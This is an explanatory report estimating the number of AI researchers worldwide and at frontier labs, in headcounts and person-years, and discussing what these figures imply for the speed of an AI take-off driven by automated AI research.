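# How many AI researchers there are, how much research they have done, and what this implies about the speed of take-off

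## What is being counted, and why does it matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of developing new AI methods and systems. People have done it under that name since a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Forecasters look at how many people do this research at a given time and how much research people have done in total. They use both quantities to judge how fast AI is likely to advance, and above all how fast it would advance if AI systems did the research themselves. Nobody knows either quantity well. Counts of AI researchers differ by a factor of a hundred or more, mostly because people disagree about who is a researcher.

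### Researchers, person-years, flow and stock

In this report, an AI researcher is a person whose work is to develop new AI methods or systems. This includes a doctoral student who tests a new way of training a model and a company engineer who redesigns the training software to run across thousands of chips, but not a radiologist who uses a finished model to read scans.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international rulebook for statistics on research and development (R&D), has a similar definition for science as a whole, describing researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks statisticians to classify people by the tasks they do on a project rather than by their education or job title. A technician with only a secondary education who does a researcher's work therefore counts as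 a researcher. Doctoral students engaged in research also count, as do managers who plan the scientific side of a project. The rule is sensible but hard to apply to AI, because the OECD lists developing software among the typical tasks of researchers and preparing computer programs among those of technicians, and in machine learning the same person often does both.

Another weakness of a headcount, the number of people involved, is that many people do research for only part of their time. Statisticians therefore also use full-time equivalents, the hours a person spends on research in a year divided by the hours in a normal working year. A professor who teaches for 60% of the year and does research for the rest adds 1 to the headcount and 0.4 to the full-time equivalents. The OECD wants both figures, because leaving out part-timers would understate the effort and counting each as a whole researcher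 would overstate it. Headcounts can also count someone twice, such as an academic who consults for a company. Under the OECD's rules, nobody can supply more than one full-time equivalent in a year, so an engineer who works eighty hours a week adds no more than a colleague who works forty.

A person-year is the work one person does in a year of full-time work. A field's research flow is the number of person-years of research it does per year, and its research stock is the total number of person-years it has done so far. Suppose 100 people work full time in a new field for three years, and then 200 people do so for two years. The stock is then 100 × 3 + 200 × 2 = 700 person-years, and the flow at the end is 200 person-years per year. At that rate, doubling the stock would take another three and a half years, but with 2,000 people it would take a little over four months.

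In a field that has grown for a long time, most of the stock is recent. If the flow grows steadily by 20% a year, the stock settles at about six times the latest year's flow, and the last five years account for 60% of it. Errors in the count for the past few years therefore affect the total much more than errors in the count for the 1970s, which barely change it.

Person-years measure only quantity. A year in which someone invents a method that the whole field adopts counts the same as a year that leads nowhere. Quality-adjusted research years weight each person-year by how much the researcher contributes, so a year from someone five times as productive as the average counts as five. However, there is no agreed way to set the weights. Jonah Sinick, who co-wrote a survey of the field's size for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, uses the quality-adjusted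 measure in principle but concedes that the available statistics mostly capture quantity.

The number of researchers can grow much faster than the effective research effort. Sinick cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who found in 1961 that the number of scientists had tended to double about every 15 years. By stricter measures of quality the doubling took 20 years, and by looser ones only 10. Over sixty years, the stricter measures would give eightfold growth and the looser ones sixty-fourfold. If AI research has followed a similar pattern, a count of everyone who publishes a paper exaggerates how fast the effective effort has grown.

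### Why calendar years are a poor measure

The field of AI began with a few dozen people, who did much less research in a year than today's field does. Forecasts that extrapolate from the past seventy years of progress by calendar time can mislead because they ignore this growth. Sinick argues that funding, quality-adjusted research years and computing power are all more relevant to forecasts than calendar time, and that a forecaster who wants to use them must first find out how much of each went into the progress so far.

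Forecasts based on calendar time can differ widely from forecasts based on research effort. Suppose that AI systems improve by ten points on some test in each of two decades, with 1,000 researchers in the first decade and 10,000 in the second. Extrapolating from the dates alone suggests that the next ten points will take another ten years, however many researchers there are. But the first ten points took 10,000 person-years of work, and the second ten took 100,000. If the effort required rises tenfold again, the next ten points will take a million person-years, which is a century of work for 10,000 researchers or a decade for 100,000.

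The same correction applies to arguments from failure. Some people hold that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, must be the only workable route to machine intelligence, since clever people have spent some 75 years looking for a better one without success. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2025) noticed that the strength of this argument depends on how many person-years the search has taken, which nobody had estimated. If only forty people had searched for those 75 years, their failure would be weak evidence that nothing better exists, and much weaker than failure after a million person-years. niplav therefore modelled the number of researchers in each year since 1956 and added the years together, warning that the meaning of "AI researcher" has changed over that time.

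Research effort is also an imperfect measure. A researcher in 2020 had far more computing power than one in 1970, so part of the progress that seems to come from labour actually comes from better machines. AI also borrows ideas from other fields, such as methods from statistics, an example Sinick mentions. Progress per person-year includes these effects, but it is still a better guide than progress per year whenever the number of researchers is changing fast, as it has been in AI.

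### What a take-off is, and where the numbers come in

Developers can improve AI systems in two broad ways. They can use more computing power, or compute, to train models, run experiments or run finished models, or they can improve the software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines software as nearly everything apart from the hardware: the neural network's design, the training method, the choice of data, and the tools and instructions that surround a finished model. Software progress is the improvement that comes from these sources with compute held fixed. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. Some gains are harder to express this way because the new system does things that no earlier one could do at all, and Forethought thinks these may be most of the gains.

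AI systems already do some of the work of finding such improvements. An automated researcher would be an AI system that can do everything a human AI researcher does. Because it is software, its owner could run many copies at once and have them work on a better version of themselves, which could then do the same. If each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner, the result is an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress. A software intelligence explosion is one that happens through software alone, without any growth in compute. Such an acceleration is far from certain. The difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than the number of automated researchers, in which case progress would be quick for a while and then slow down.

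Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A take-off could last months or decades, and it could in principle happen without an intelligence explosion, through a long and steady expansion of compute.

Arguments about the speed of take-off depend on comparing the research labour that AI could supply with the research labour that humans have supplied. The natural unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI labour that does the research work of one human researcher. Forethought guesses that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some form of AI software research today, and expects automated researchers to supply the labour of millions of top-notch researchers before long. But Forethought also points out that most of those people do not work on the most advanced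 systems. If AI supplies 5 million researcher-equivalents and there are 500,000 human researchers of all kinds, research labour grows about tenfold. If only 5,000 of those people are advancing the most capable models, the relevant increase is a thousandfold.

The stock of past research matters because, in the standard growth model, progress depends on how many times that stock doubles. AI labour equivalent to 5 million researchers would double a stock of 5 million person-years in one year, but a stock of 500,000 in about five weeks. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore becomes a tenfold uncertainty about how long the first doubling of a take-off would take. The comparison is also misleading if AI labour and the human stock are defined differently, for example if AI labour is measured in top researchers and the stock includes every student who ever wrote a paper on the subject.

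### Why there is no official count

Governments count workers by occupation, and the American list of occupations has no entry for AI researchers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists* covers the nearest occupation, which had 40,300 jobs in the United States in 2024. This category includes people who design programming languages, robots and computer hardware, and it seems to miss much of the AI industry. The federal government accounted for 29% of the jobs and software publishers for only 6%, or about 2,400, so many people who develop AI at technology companies are presumably counted as software developers or data scientists. The list dates from 2018, before large language models became an industry. Under the timetable in the Bureau's *2028 SOC Revision*, a new list should be final in 2027 and in use from 2028.

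The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that occupational codes include whole professions in which only some people develop AI, and miss AI developers in professions that sound unrelated. Many analysts now search job advertisements for AI skills instead. This method keeps up with the technology, but a single keyword can be enough to classify an ordinary office job as an "AI job", so the total mixes people who build AI with people who only use it.

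Estimates of the AI workforce depend heavily on who is counted. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to identify job advertisements for work that directly contributes to the technical development of AI systems, then multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it. CSET's older method, which counts entire occupations, gives nearly 28 million, more than fifty times as many. The lower figure assumes that advertisements reflect the existing workforce, which nobody has tested directly for AI jobs. It also includes many people who are not AI researchers in the sense used here, such as project managers on technical teams and people who adapt or deploy existing models.

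Job titles do little to identify researchers. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found that 94% of advertisements for machine learning engineers were for AI development work, but only 52% of those for data scientists. Titles are even less informative at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI has advertised separately for research scientists and research engineers, but expects both to do research. Anthropic tells applicants on its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". About half of its technical staff have doctorates and about half had no previous experience in machine learning, so qualifications would not identify the researchers either.

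The labs do not consistently publish how many researchers they employ. The public figures are mostly for total headcount and often come from journalists. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown that year from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, but these figures include lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers. The research group Epoch AI studied the labs' public job advertisements and found that within a year the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If the companies fill those posts, researchers will make up a smaller share of the staff, and anyone who applies an old ratio of researchers to staff to a new headcount will overestimate the number of researchers.

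## How many people do AI research worldwide?

There is no official count of AI researchers worldwide, so estimates are based on other data, such as published papers, online career profiles or job advertisements. Recent estimates range from about 26,000 people to more than a million. The evidence suggests that around 230,000 people a year post AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, often before peer review. The whole field probably does as much research as 130,000 people working full time, but that figure depends on several guesses and could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

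### Estimates from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Element AI, a Montreal start-up, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide had the skills to build machine learning systems. Journalists and recruiters repeated the number, although it was unclear how the company had arrived at it. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, Element AI explained in February 2018 that it had only looked for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. It had then searched LinkedIn and found about 22,000 people who had earned a doctorate since 2015, mentioned a term such as deep learning or robotics, and had the right programming skills. Without the cut-off year for the doctorate, the number rose to at most 90,000. Only about 5,000 people were publishing and presenting cutting-edge work. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada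 has third-largest concentration* mentions another search, which found 6,138 people who named specific pieces of software, a requirement meant to exclude those who used AI as a buzzword.

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, estimated that there were 200,000 to 300,000 AI researchers and industry practitioners. Late in 2018 Diffbot, a Californian company whose software extracts facts from web pages, reported 720,325 people with machine learning skills. Diffbot's number is larger even though machine learning is only one part of AI, probably because Diffbot searched widely and counted anyone who could write the code, with or without a doctorate. Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise* explains that the software worked in several languages and read CVs, staff biographies, faculty directories and code repositories.

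Element AI (2019) counted 36,524 self-identified specialists, 66% more than a year earlier. It also counted 22,400 authors at 21 conferences, up from three conferences the year before, and about 4,000 of these authors did research with a notable impact, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*. Element AI put the real growth in conference authors at 19%, so the jump from the previous year's 5,000 mostly reflects the change in method. In 2020 the company counted 477,956 people in the AI industry. Only 1% of them, fewer than 5,000 people, were in research roles, and 1,600 of those were in the United States, according to BetaKit's *Canada punches above its weight with AI researchers*. The other 99% worked in engineering or on turning AI into products.

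Two of these companies also had a commercial interest in the answer. Element AI sold AI services, which look more valuable if experts are scarce, and Diffbot wanted to show customers what its database could do.

### Counting the authors of papers

Most current worldwide counts start from authors, because a paper is better evidence of research than a job title. The narrowest count, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers only the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest and most selective in the field. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, which had 25,677 authors between them. The Carnegie researchers used AI tools to trace the careers of more than 10,000 of them, and they regard the whole group as the field's elite.

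The study continues the work of MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. If that were still right, the field would have about 128,000 researchers. However, the 20% is a judgement about how selective the conference is rather than a measurement, and NeurIPS has grown quickly. It accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, fewer than half as many as in 2025, and it seems unlikely that the world's supply of elite researchers more than doubled in three years. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) also reports that the average number of authors per paper has increased about threefold since 1987, partly because of real collaboration and partly because teams now credit more kinds of contribution. The same amount of research can therefore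 produce more authors.

Conference organisers report attendance every year, but the total is a poor measure of how many researchers there are, because it counts a person who goes to three conferences three times and leaves out the many researchers who go to none. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of about 101,000 for the main conferences in 2025, including 26,380 at NeurIPS. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) adds that the figures combine in-person and online attendance, which makes the trend hard to interpret too.

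A broader count comes from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and Dongbi, a data company in Shenzhen. They analysed 96,961 papers from 2015 to 2024, covering nearly 200,000 researchers, according to Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*. This group is less select than the NeurIPS authors, but the count uses only papers from leading journals and conferences, which leaves out most of what the field publishes. Because it spans ten years, it also includes anyone who wrote one such paper as a student in 2016 and then left the field.

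How much this matters depends on how quickly people leave. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individuals who post computer science papers on arXiv and found very high turnover. Of the roughly 156,000 people who posted a paper in 2021, 56% posted none in 2025. The number of authors still almost doubled to 308,583, because 203,928 people who first appeared after 2021 were active in 2025. About three quarters of the people who joined arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, some in medicine or engineering.

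Li and colleagues also looked separately at eight AI-related categories, including machine learning, computer vision, language processing and robotics. Between 2010 and 2025, 569,869 people posted at least one paper in these categories, or 72% of all computer science authors on the site. Li and colleagues do not give the number for 2025 alone. The share in a single recent year is probably a little higher, because AI has grown faster than the rest of computer science. A share of 75% would mean about 231,000 AI authors in 2025, well under half of the sixteen-year total. The sixteen-year total overstates how many people currently do AI research, but a one-year count understates it because it misses people who publish only every other year.

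Mistaken identity is a fairly small problem, even though thousands of authors in the field share a few common surnames. When Li and colleagues cleaned the names and matched them to individuals, the number of authors in 2025 fell by only 1.4%. The choice of which papers count as AI makes far more difference. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives 60,000 AI publications for 2024, based on a database owned by the research technology company Digital Science. Stanford HAI gives 258,000 for the same year, using a different database and an automatic classifier that recognises thousands of topics. A team that includes four times as many papers as another will usually find many more researchers too.

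The same problem affects counts for single countries. Digital Science reports 30,000 active AI researchers in China, whereas UNIDO and Dongbi report 52,000, according to *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025). Part of the gap may arise because Digital Science counts people who are active now, while UNIDO and Dongbi count people who published at some point in a decade. The ranking of countries also depends on the source. UNIDO and Dongbi found more researchers in the United States (over 63,000) than in China, but 41% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 worked in China and 34% in the United States. Both results can be right, because the first covers ten years of journals and conferences and the second covers a single recent meeting after a period of rapid Chinese growth.

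Every count of authors also depends on what the databases contain. ETO's *The state of global AI research* leaves out articles published only in Chinese and all non-public research, so the true Chinese total must be higher than the total in its data. About half of the AI publications in OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, lack institutional affiliations, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). The missing affiliations affect national shares more than the worldwide total.

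### Counting profiles and job advertisements

Counts based on career profiles can include people who never publish. The AI Index uses data from the company Zeki, which looks for visible AI work such as papers, datasets and new models. In 2025 it counted 220,520 "authors and inventors" in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries in the Index, which do not include China, is about 523,000.

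Stanford HAI calls these people "top" authors and inventors, but half a million people are too many to be an elite. Their qualifications and fields also vary. About 51% of those in the United Kingdom have a doctorate, compared with only 19% of those in India, and healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialisms. Many people in the data therefore probably use AI methods to study something else, such as proteins or medical scans, and would not be AI researchers in the narrow sense.

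Keyword searches produce even larger numbers. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and classifies anyone with an AI-related term in a job title or description as "AI talent", which gives 1.2 million people in the United States alone. By contrast, *Who is Building the Generative AI We Use?*, by the labour market data company Lightcast, finds only about 40,000 Americans in dedicated AI engineering roles, mostly machine learning engineers. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita also used Lightcast data, but estimated 519,000 American AI development workers. Nearly all of this thirteenfold difference must come from people who develop AI under other titles, such as data scientist, data engineer or vice president of engineering.

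Replacing keywords with judgement is difficult because researchers are so rare. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used language models and keyword filters to assess CVs and look for machine learning researchers among the 3.27 million employees of 403 consulting firms. On a test set, their method recognised 79% of the real researchers and wrongly accepted 7.4% of everyone else. Across 3.27 million people, that error rate would produce about 240,000 false positives. Schons and colleagues corrected for this with prior assumptions about how common researchers are in such firms, and estimated that there were 1,121, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. When the team applied them to Anthropic, using only keywords, they got nine researchers among 2,000 employees, which they call implausible.

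The same difficulty affects job advertisements. To train their classifier, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita had experts label 1,023 advertisements by hand, then wrote more than sixty rules that software used to label another 50,000. On a test sample of 108 advertisements, the classifier found 96% of those for AI development, and 86% of its selections were correct. But AI development made up about 40% of the test sample, whereas the classifier selected only 0.8% of all American advertisements in 2025. The test was too small to rule out that the classifier wrongly selects one in 250 ordinary advertisements, which would mean that half of its selections in the real data were mistakes.

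Advertisements also measure hiring rather than employment. The classifier found 331,445 advertisements for AI development jobs in 2025, nearly two for every three people in the estimated workforce of 519,000, and probably more than employers would hire in a year. CSET warns that some employers advertise jobs they do not mean to fill, and that others copy requirements from a template. The workforce estimate uses only the proportion of AI advertisements within each occupation, so fake advertisements distort it only if they are more common for AI jobs than for other jobs in the same occupation.

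A broad definition inflates the count much more. CSET's *China's AI Workforce*, an earlier study that classified advertisements by occupation, counted more than 30% of 6.8 million Chinese job advertisements as AI or AI-related. The technical part alone was 14%, or 955,000 advertisements. The share in the newer American data is below 1%, and China is unlikely to have fourteen times as much demand for AI developers as the United States.

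### From elite authors to all developers

Much of the disagreement between the counts arises because they cover different populations, which is easier to see when they are arranged from narrowest to widest. The American column is the fairest comparison because the sources differ in which countries they cover.

| Who is in the count | United States | World | Source and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS | about 8,700 | 25,677 | Carnegie Endowment, 2025 |
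| Authors in leading AI journals and conferences | over 63,000 | nearly 200,000 | UNIDO and Dongbi, reported by Zhang and Peng, 2015–2024 |
| Authors of AI papers on arXiv in one year | no figure | about 231,000 | estimate from Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| People with any visible AI work, including data and models | 220,520 | about 523,000 in 21 countries, without China | Stanford HAI, 2025 |
| All AI development workers, including those who adapt or deploy models and some managers | about 519,000 | perhaps 1.5 to 2 million | Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, March 2026; the world figure is an extrapolation |

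The populations overlap only roughly, since some professors who publish at NeurIPS would not appear in AI workforce data. Still, the American figure in the last row is sixty times the one in the first, and all the American figures could be correct.

The last figure in the world column is a rough extrapolation, because nobody has applied the classifier to the whole world. The AI Index data include 2.4 times as many people in the 21 countries together as in the United States alone, so scaling up the 519,000 American developers would give about 1.2 million. China has 0.8 to 1.2 times as many researchers as the United States, depending on whether one uses the UNIDO and Dongbi data or the NeurIPS authors, and would add 430,000 to 630,000. The calculation assumes that every country has the same ratio of developers to authors. That is doubtful for India, whose large software industry publishes little,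 so the total may well be higher.

A few numbers are too broad for the table. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) draws on a catalogue of 5,299,148 people who have written English-language computer science papers since 1990. Some arguments about AI progress might need a number this broad, because ideas from databases or chip design also help AI. But most of these people never worked on AI, and many have retired or changed careers.

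The row for arXiv authors is the best starting point for counting AI researchers in the narrow sense. It covers the whole world and a single recent year, and everyone in it has contributed to at least one piece of research. However, it includes too many people who barely took part and undercounts researchers who work in secret.

### From authors to full-time researchers

The OECD's full-time equivalents are the right unit for measuring how much research the 231,000 authors do, but converting the headcount requires assumptions because nobody has surveyed how AI authors spend their time.

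I start with occasional authors because there are so many of them. Li and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Their figures imply that about 43% of computer science authors on arXiv in 2025 were credited with less than a quarter of a paper that year. Nine in ten of this group appeared on just one paper, which had five or more authors. Many will not continue, since about 30% of people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022 did not publish in the field again within three years, even though most had started out with an experienced co-author. I assume that the 43% also applies to AI, which gives 99,000 occasional authors, and that each spends a fifth of the year on AI research.

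The other 132,000 publish more regularly. Suppose that half are students, mainly doctoral students, who spend 70% of a working year on research and the rest on courses and teaching. Suppose that the other half are academics, company employees and scientists from other fields, who spend half their time on AI research, since professors also lecture and sit on committees, and biologists also do research in biology. With these assumptions, the authors amount to about 99,000 full-time equivalents.

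Unpublished work in industry is the hardest part to estimate. Companies produced only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but nearly 92% of the notable models released in 2025, so they can evidently do a great deal of research without publishing much. In 2020, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* reported that five large companies had increased their machine learning research staff by 27% in a year without a matching rise in publications. If companies account for 11.5% of the 99,000 full-time equivalents, their published research takes about 11,000. Suppose that their unpublished research takes three times as many.

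| Group | People | Share of the year spent on AI research | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional authors | 99,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Students who publish regularly | 66,000 | 70% | 46,000 |
| Other regular authors | 66,000 | 50% | 33,000 |
| Company researchers whose work stays unpublished | 34,000 | 100% | 34,000 |
| Total | 265,000 | | 133,000 |

The field would then do about 133,000 person-years of research per year, which is less than half the number of people who post computer science papers on arXiv (308,583). On more pessimistic assumptions, the three groups of authors spend 10%, 50% and 30% of the year on research and companies do as much unpublished research as published, which lowers the total to about 70,000. On more generous ones, the shares are 30%, 90% and 70% and companies do ten times as much unpublished research as published. This raises the total to about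 290,000, more than half of which is unpublished company work. Surveying a few thousand company engineers about how they spend their time would therefore improve the estimate more than another count of authors.

The estimate of 133,000 may be too low. If one in fifteen of the 519,000 American AI developers did unpublished research full time, they would account for all 34,000 of the company researchers in the table, leaving none for China or Europe. The estimate also leaves out people who publish only outside arXiv. Stanford HAI counted 124,000 AI journal articles in 2024, compared with about 63,000 papers in arXiv and similar repositories. But much of the journal literature probably applies known methods to new problems. Many arXiv authors do the same, so the estimate is too high if only research on new methods counts.

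The work also seems to be very unevenly spread. In Li and colleagues' data, about 2,500 people, less than 1% of authors in 2025, earned credit for more than four papers each and together produced 11% of all papers, though the number of papers is a poor guide to quality.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match experts at AI research, and if running them costs about what it does today, a single frontier developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Two million would be fifteen times the 133,000 full-time researchers in the whole field, most of whom are not top researchers.

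## How many people work on the most advanced models?

A few frontier labs build the most capable models, and most of the field's roughly 133,000 full-time researchers have no part in that work. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, probably the three largest of these labs, had about 21,000 employees between them. If a quarter of them are researchers, the three labs do about 5,000 person-years of research a year, or 4% of the world total.

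### Why count only the frontier labs?

Many arguments about take-off use the narrow count because a software intelligence explosion would start from the best systems available, and few people outside the labs can work on those. The labs leave much of their research unpublished, so an academic often cannot find out how a lab trained its latest model. Most academics also could not afford to repeat the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times what it spent on staff. Some of that compute served customers, but even a small part of it would be far beyond a university's budget.

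The labs also intend to automate their own research. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan in Anthropic's IPO prospectus is "closing the loop", which means having AI systems improve their successors. If a lab manages this, its first automated researchers will work alongside its own research staff on its own models, which makes those staff a more natural baseline than everyone who posts an AI paper on arXiv.

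Ideas flow into the labs more easily than they flow out, so the narrow count misses some of the research behind the labs' models. Lab researchers read the published literature and use methods and software that other people developed. The count can also be too high, because labs that hide their results from one another will sometimes make the same discovery separately, and adding their staff together counts that work twice.

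### How many people the labs employ

The most reliable figure is for Anthropic, which had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The number comes from the company's prospectus, and a false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits.

The best figure for OpenAI is older and less certain. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) repeats a March Financial Times report that the company had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The Financial Times relied on two people who knew of the plan, and Reuters could not confirm the report.

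Google DeepMind had about 6,700 employees in 2025, but that estimate combines press reports with a single other source. There is too little evidence to show a trend for Meta's AI division, xAI or the Chinese lab DeepSeek. In 2025, each was estimated to have fewer people than Anthropic, which had perhaps 2,300 by the same estimates. Even less is known about most other Chinese labs. Epoch AI has left Alibaba out of its public database of AI companies because there is so little information about it.

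| Lab | Total staff | Date | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | September 2026 | company filing, reported by Nolan |
| OpenAI | 4,500 (8,000 planned for the end of 2026) | March 2026 | unnamed insiders, reported by Republic World |
| Google DeepMind | about 6,700 | 2025 | press reports and one other source |
| Meta's AI division, xAI, DeepSeek | probably under 2,300 each | 2025 | scattered estimates |

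These totals count slightly different things. Epoch AI warns that many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. For example, Google's sales force sells DeepMind's Gemini models, whereas OpenAI needs its own salespeople. A DeepMind employee is therefore more likely than an OpenAI employee to be a researcher. However, DeepMind's total leaves out some people who work on AI elsewhere at Google.

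Companies also differ in what they outsource. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found 27 openings at xAI for people to produce or label training data, work that the other labs mostly contract out. If xAI hires these people as permanent staff, its headcount will include many who do no research.

Even an official staff count can overstate how many people a company has at one time. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Epoch AI built its database, which had 40 staff records for seven companies by September 2025. The earliest OpenAI figure it mentions is 52 people in 2016, which comes from a tax form where organisations report how many individuals they employed during the calendar year. That total includes anyone who left during the year, so OpenAI probably had fewer than 52 people at the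 end of December.

### How many of them are researchers?

Job advertisements are the only recent public evidence that covers several labs, but they are weak. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson classified 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% of those at OpenAI as research. These shares describe hiring, not existing staff. A team with twenty openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and one advertisement for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none.

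The number of jobs OpenAI advertises at one time is only loosely connected to the number of people it plans to hire. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 openings for work on computer chips, 3% of the total, which implies about 700 advertised jobs. In the same month, OpenAI reportedly planned to hire 3,500 people by the end of the year. To do that, it would have to hire several people for each advertisement or keep posting new ones. Nobody outside the company knows whether research teams do this more or less than sales teams.

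Researchers probably make up well over 7% or 12% of existing staff, because both companies started as research organisations and only recently began hiring many salespeople. A quarter is a reasonable guess, but anything from a tenth to a half would fit the public evidence.

The share of employees who are researchers is probably falling. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026), the new OpenAI staff will work in product development, engineering, research and sales, and some will be specialists who help businesses use the company's tools. For example, if a quarter of the 4,500 employees in March were researchers (1,125 people), and 7% of the 3,500 new employees are too, OpenAI would have about 1,370 researchers at the end of the year. Its total staff would have grown by 78% and its research staff by 22%, so the share of researchers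 would have fallen from 25% to 17%.

The real numbers could be quite different, but a gap like this is a problem for anyone who uses staff growth to estimate the returns to research.

### How fast are the labs growing?

Published estimates of OpenAI's growth rate differ. Epoch AI's staff records, as they stood in 2025, imply that OpenAI grew about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic threefold. Another estimate from 2025 put OpenAI's growth at about 2.3-fold a year. Over five years, the two OpenAI rates would give about 14-fold and 64-fold growth.

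Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of period. OpenAI grew slowly for its first six years and quickly after it released ChatGPT in late 2022, so a calculation that starts in 2016 gives a much lower growth rate than one that starts in 2023. The table takes its 2016 figure from You and colleagues, its 2023 figures from The Information and its recent figures from Republic World and EconoTimes.

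| Lab | Period | Staff at start and end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | end of 2016 to March 2026 | 52 to 4,500 | 1.6-fold |
| OpenAI | February 2023 to March 2026 | 375 to 4,500 | 2.2-fold |
| Anthropic | 2023 | 85 to 300 | 3.5-fold |
| Anthropic | 2024 | 300 to 940 | 3.1-fold |
| Anthropic | January 2025 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7-fold |

The two OpenAI rates are close to the published 1.7 and 2.3, even though they use the same final headcount. The rate since 2023 is the better guide to the next few years. OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 would continue that rate almost exactly, whereas growth of 1.7-fold a year would bring the company to only about 7,400 by mid-2027.

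Headcount estimates also depend on the source of the data. Epoch AI uses company statements and press reports. Market research firms such as RocketReach and LeadIQ sell estimates that they compile partly from LinkedIn profiles and company surveys, but they do not fully explain their methods. For OpenAI, the two kinds of source agreed until the end of 2023, but then the commercial estimates rose to about twice the press figures. A series that relied mainly on the commercial estimates showed OpenAI with about 7,400 employees in 2025, doubling every year. The later report of 4,500 suggests that this was much too high, because OpenAI would otherwise have had to lose nearly 3,000 people within months during a hiring boom.

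Anthropic's growth rate was about 2.4-fold in the commercial estimates, compared with threefold in the press reports. DeepMind's rate was only 1.4-fold. Some sources give only the year of a headcount, so careless dating adds further error. Moving such figures from the middle of the year to another month can change the calculated growth from, for example, 2.0-fold to 2.4-fold.

None of these growth rates can last long. If Anthropic tripled its staff every year, it would have 9.4 million employees in 2033, more than the 6.4 million people who now work in the American technology industry. Anthropic's growth has already slowed in each period since 2023.

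### How much research do the labs do in a year?

In 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave a rough estimate that hundreds or perhaps low thousands of person-years of relevant research were going into frontier AI each year. He said this in passing in an online discussion, with no calculation behind it, but it can be checked against the staff data.

In mid-2025 OpenAI had about 2,600 employees and Anthropic about 1,500, if both grew steadily between the known headcounts. Including DeepMind's 6,700, the total was about 10,800. If a quarter of them did research full time, the three labs did 2,700 person-years of research a year, which fits an estimate of "low thousands". The figure would be about 1,100 if the share were a tenth and 5,400 if it were half. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek would add several hundred more on most assumptions.

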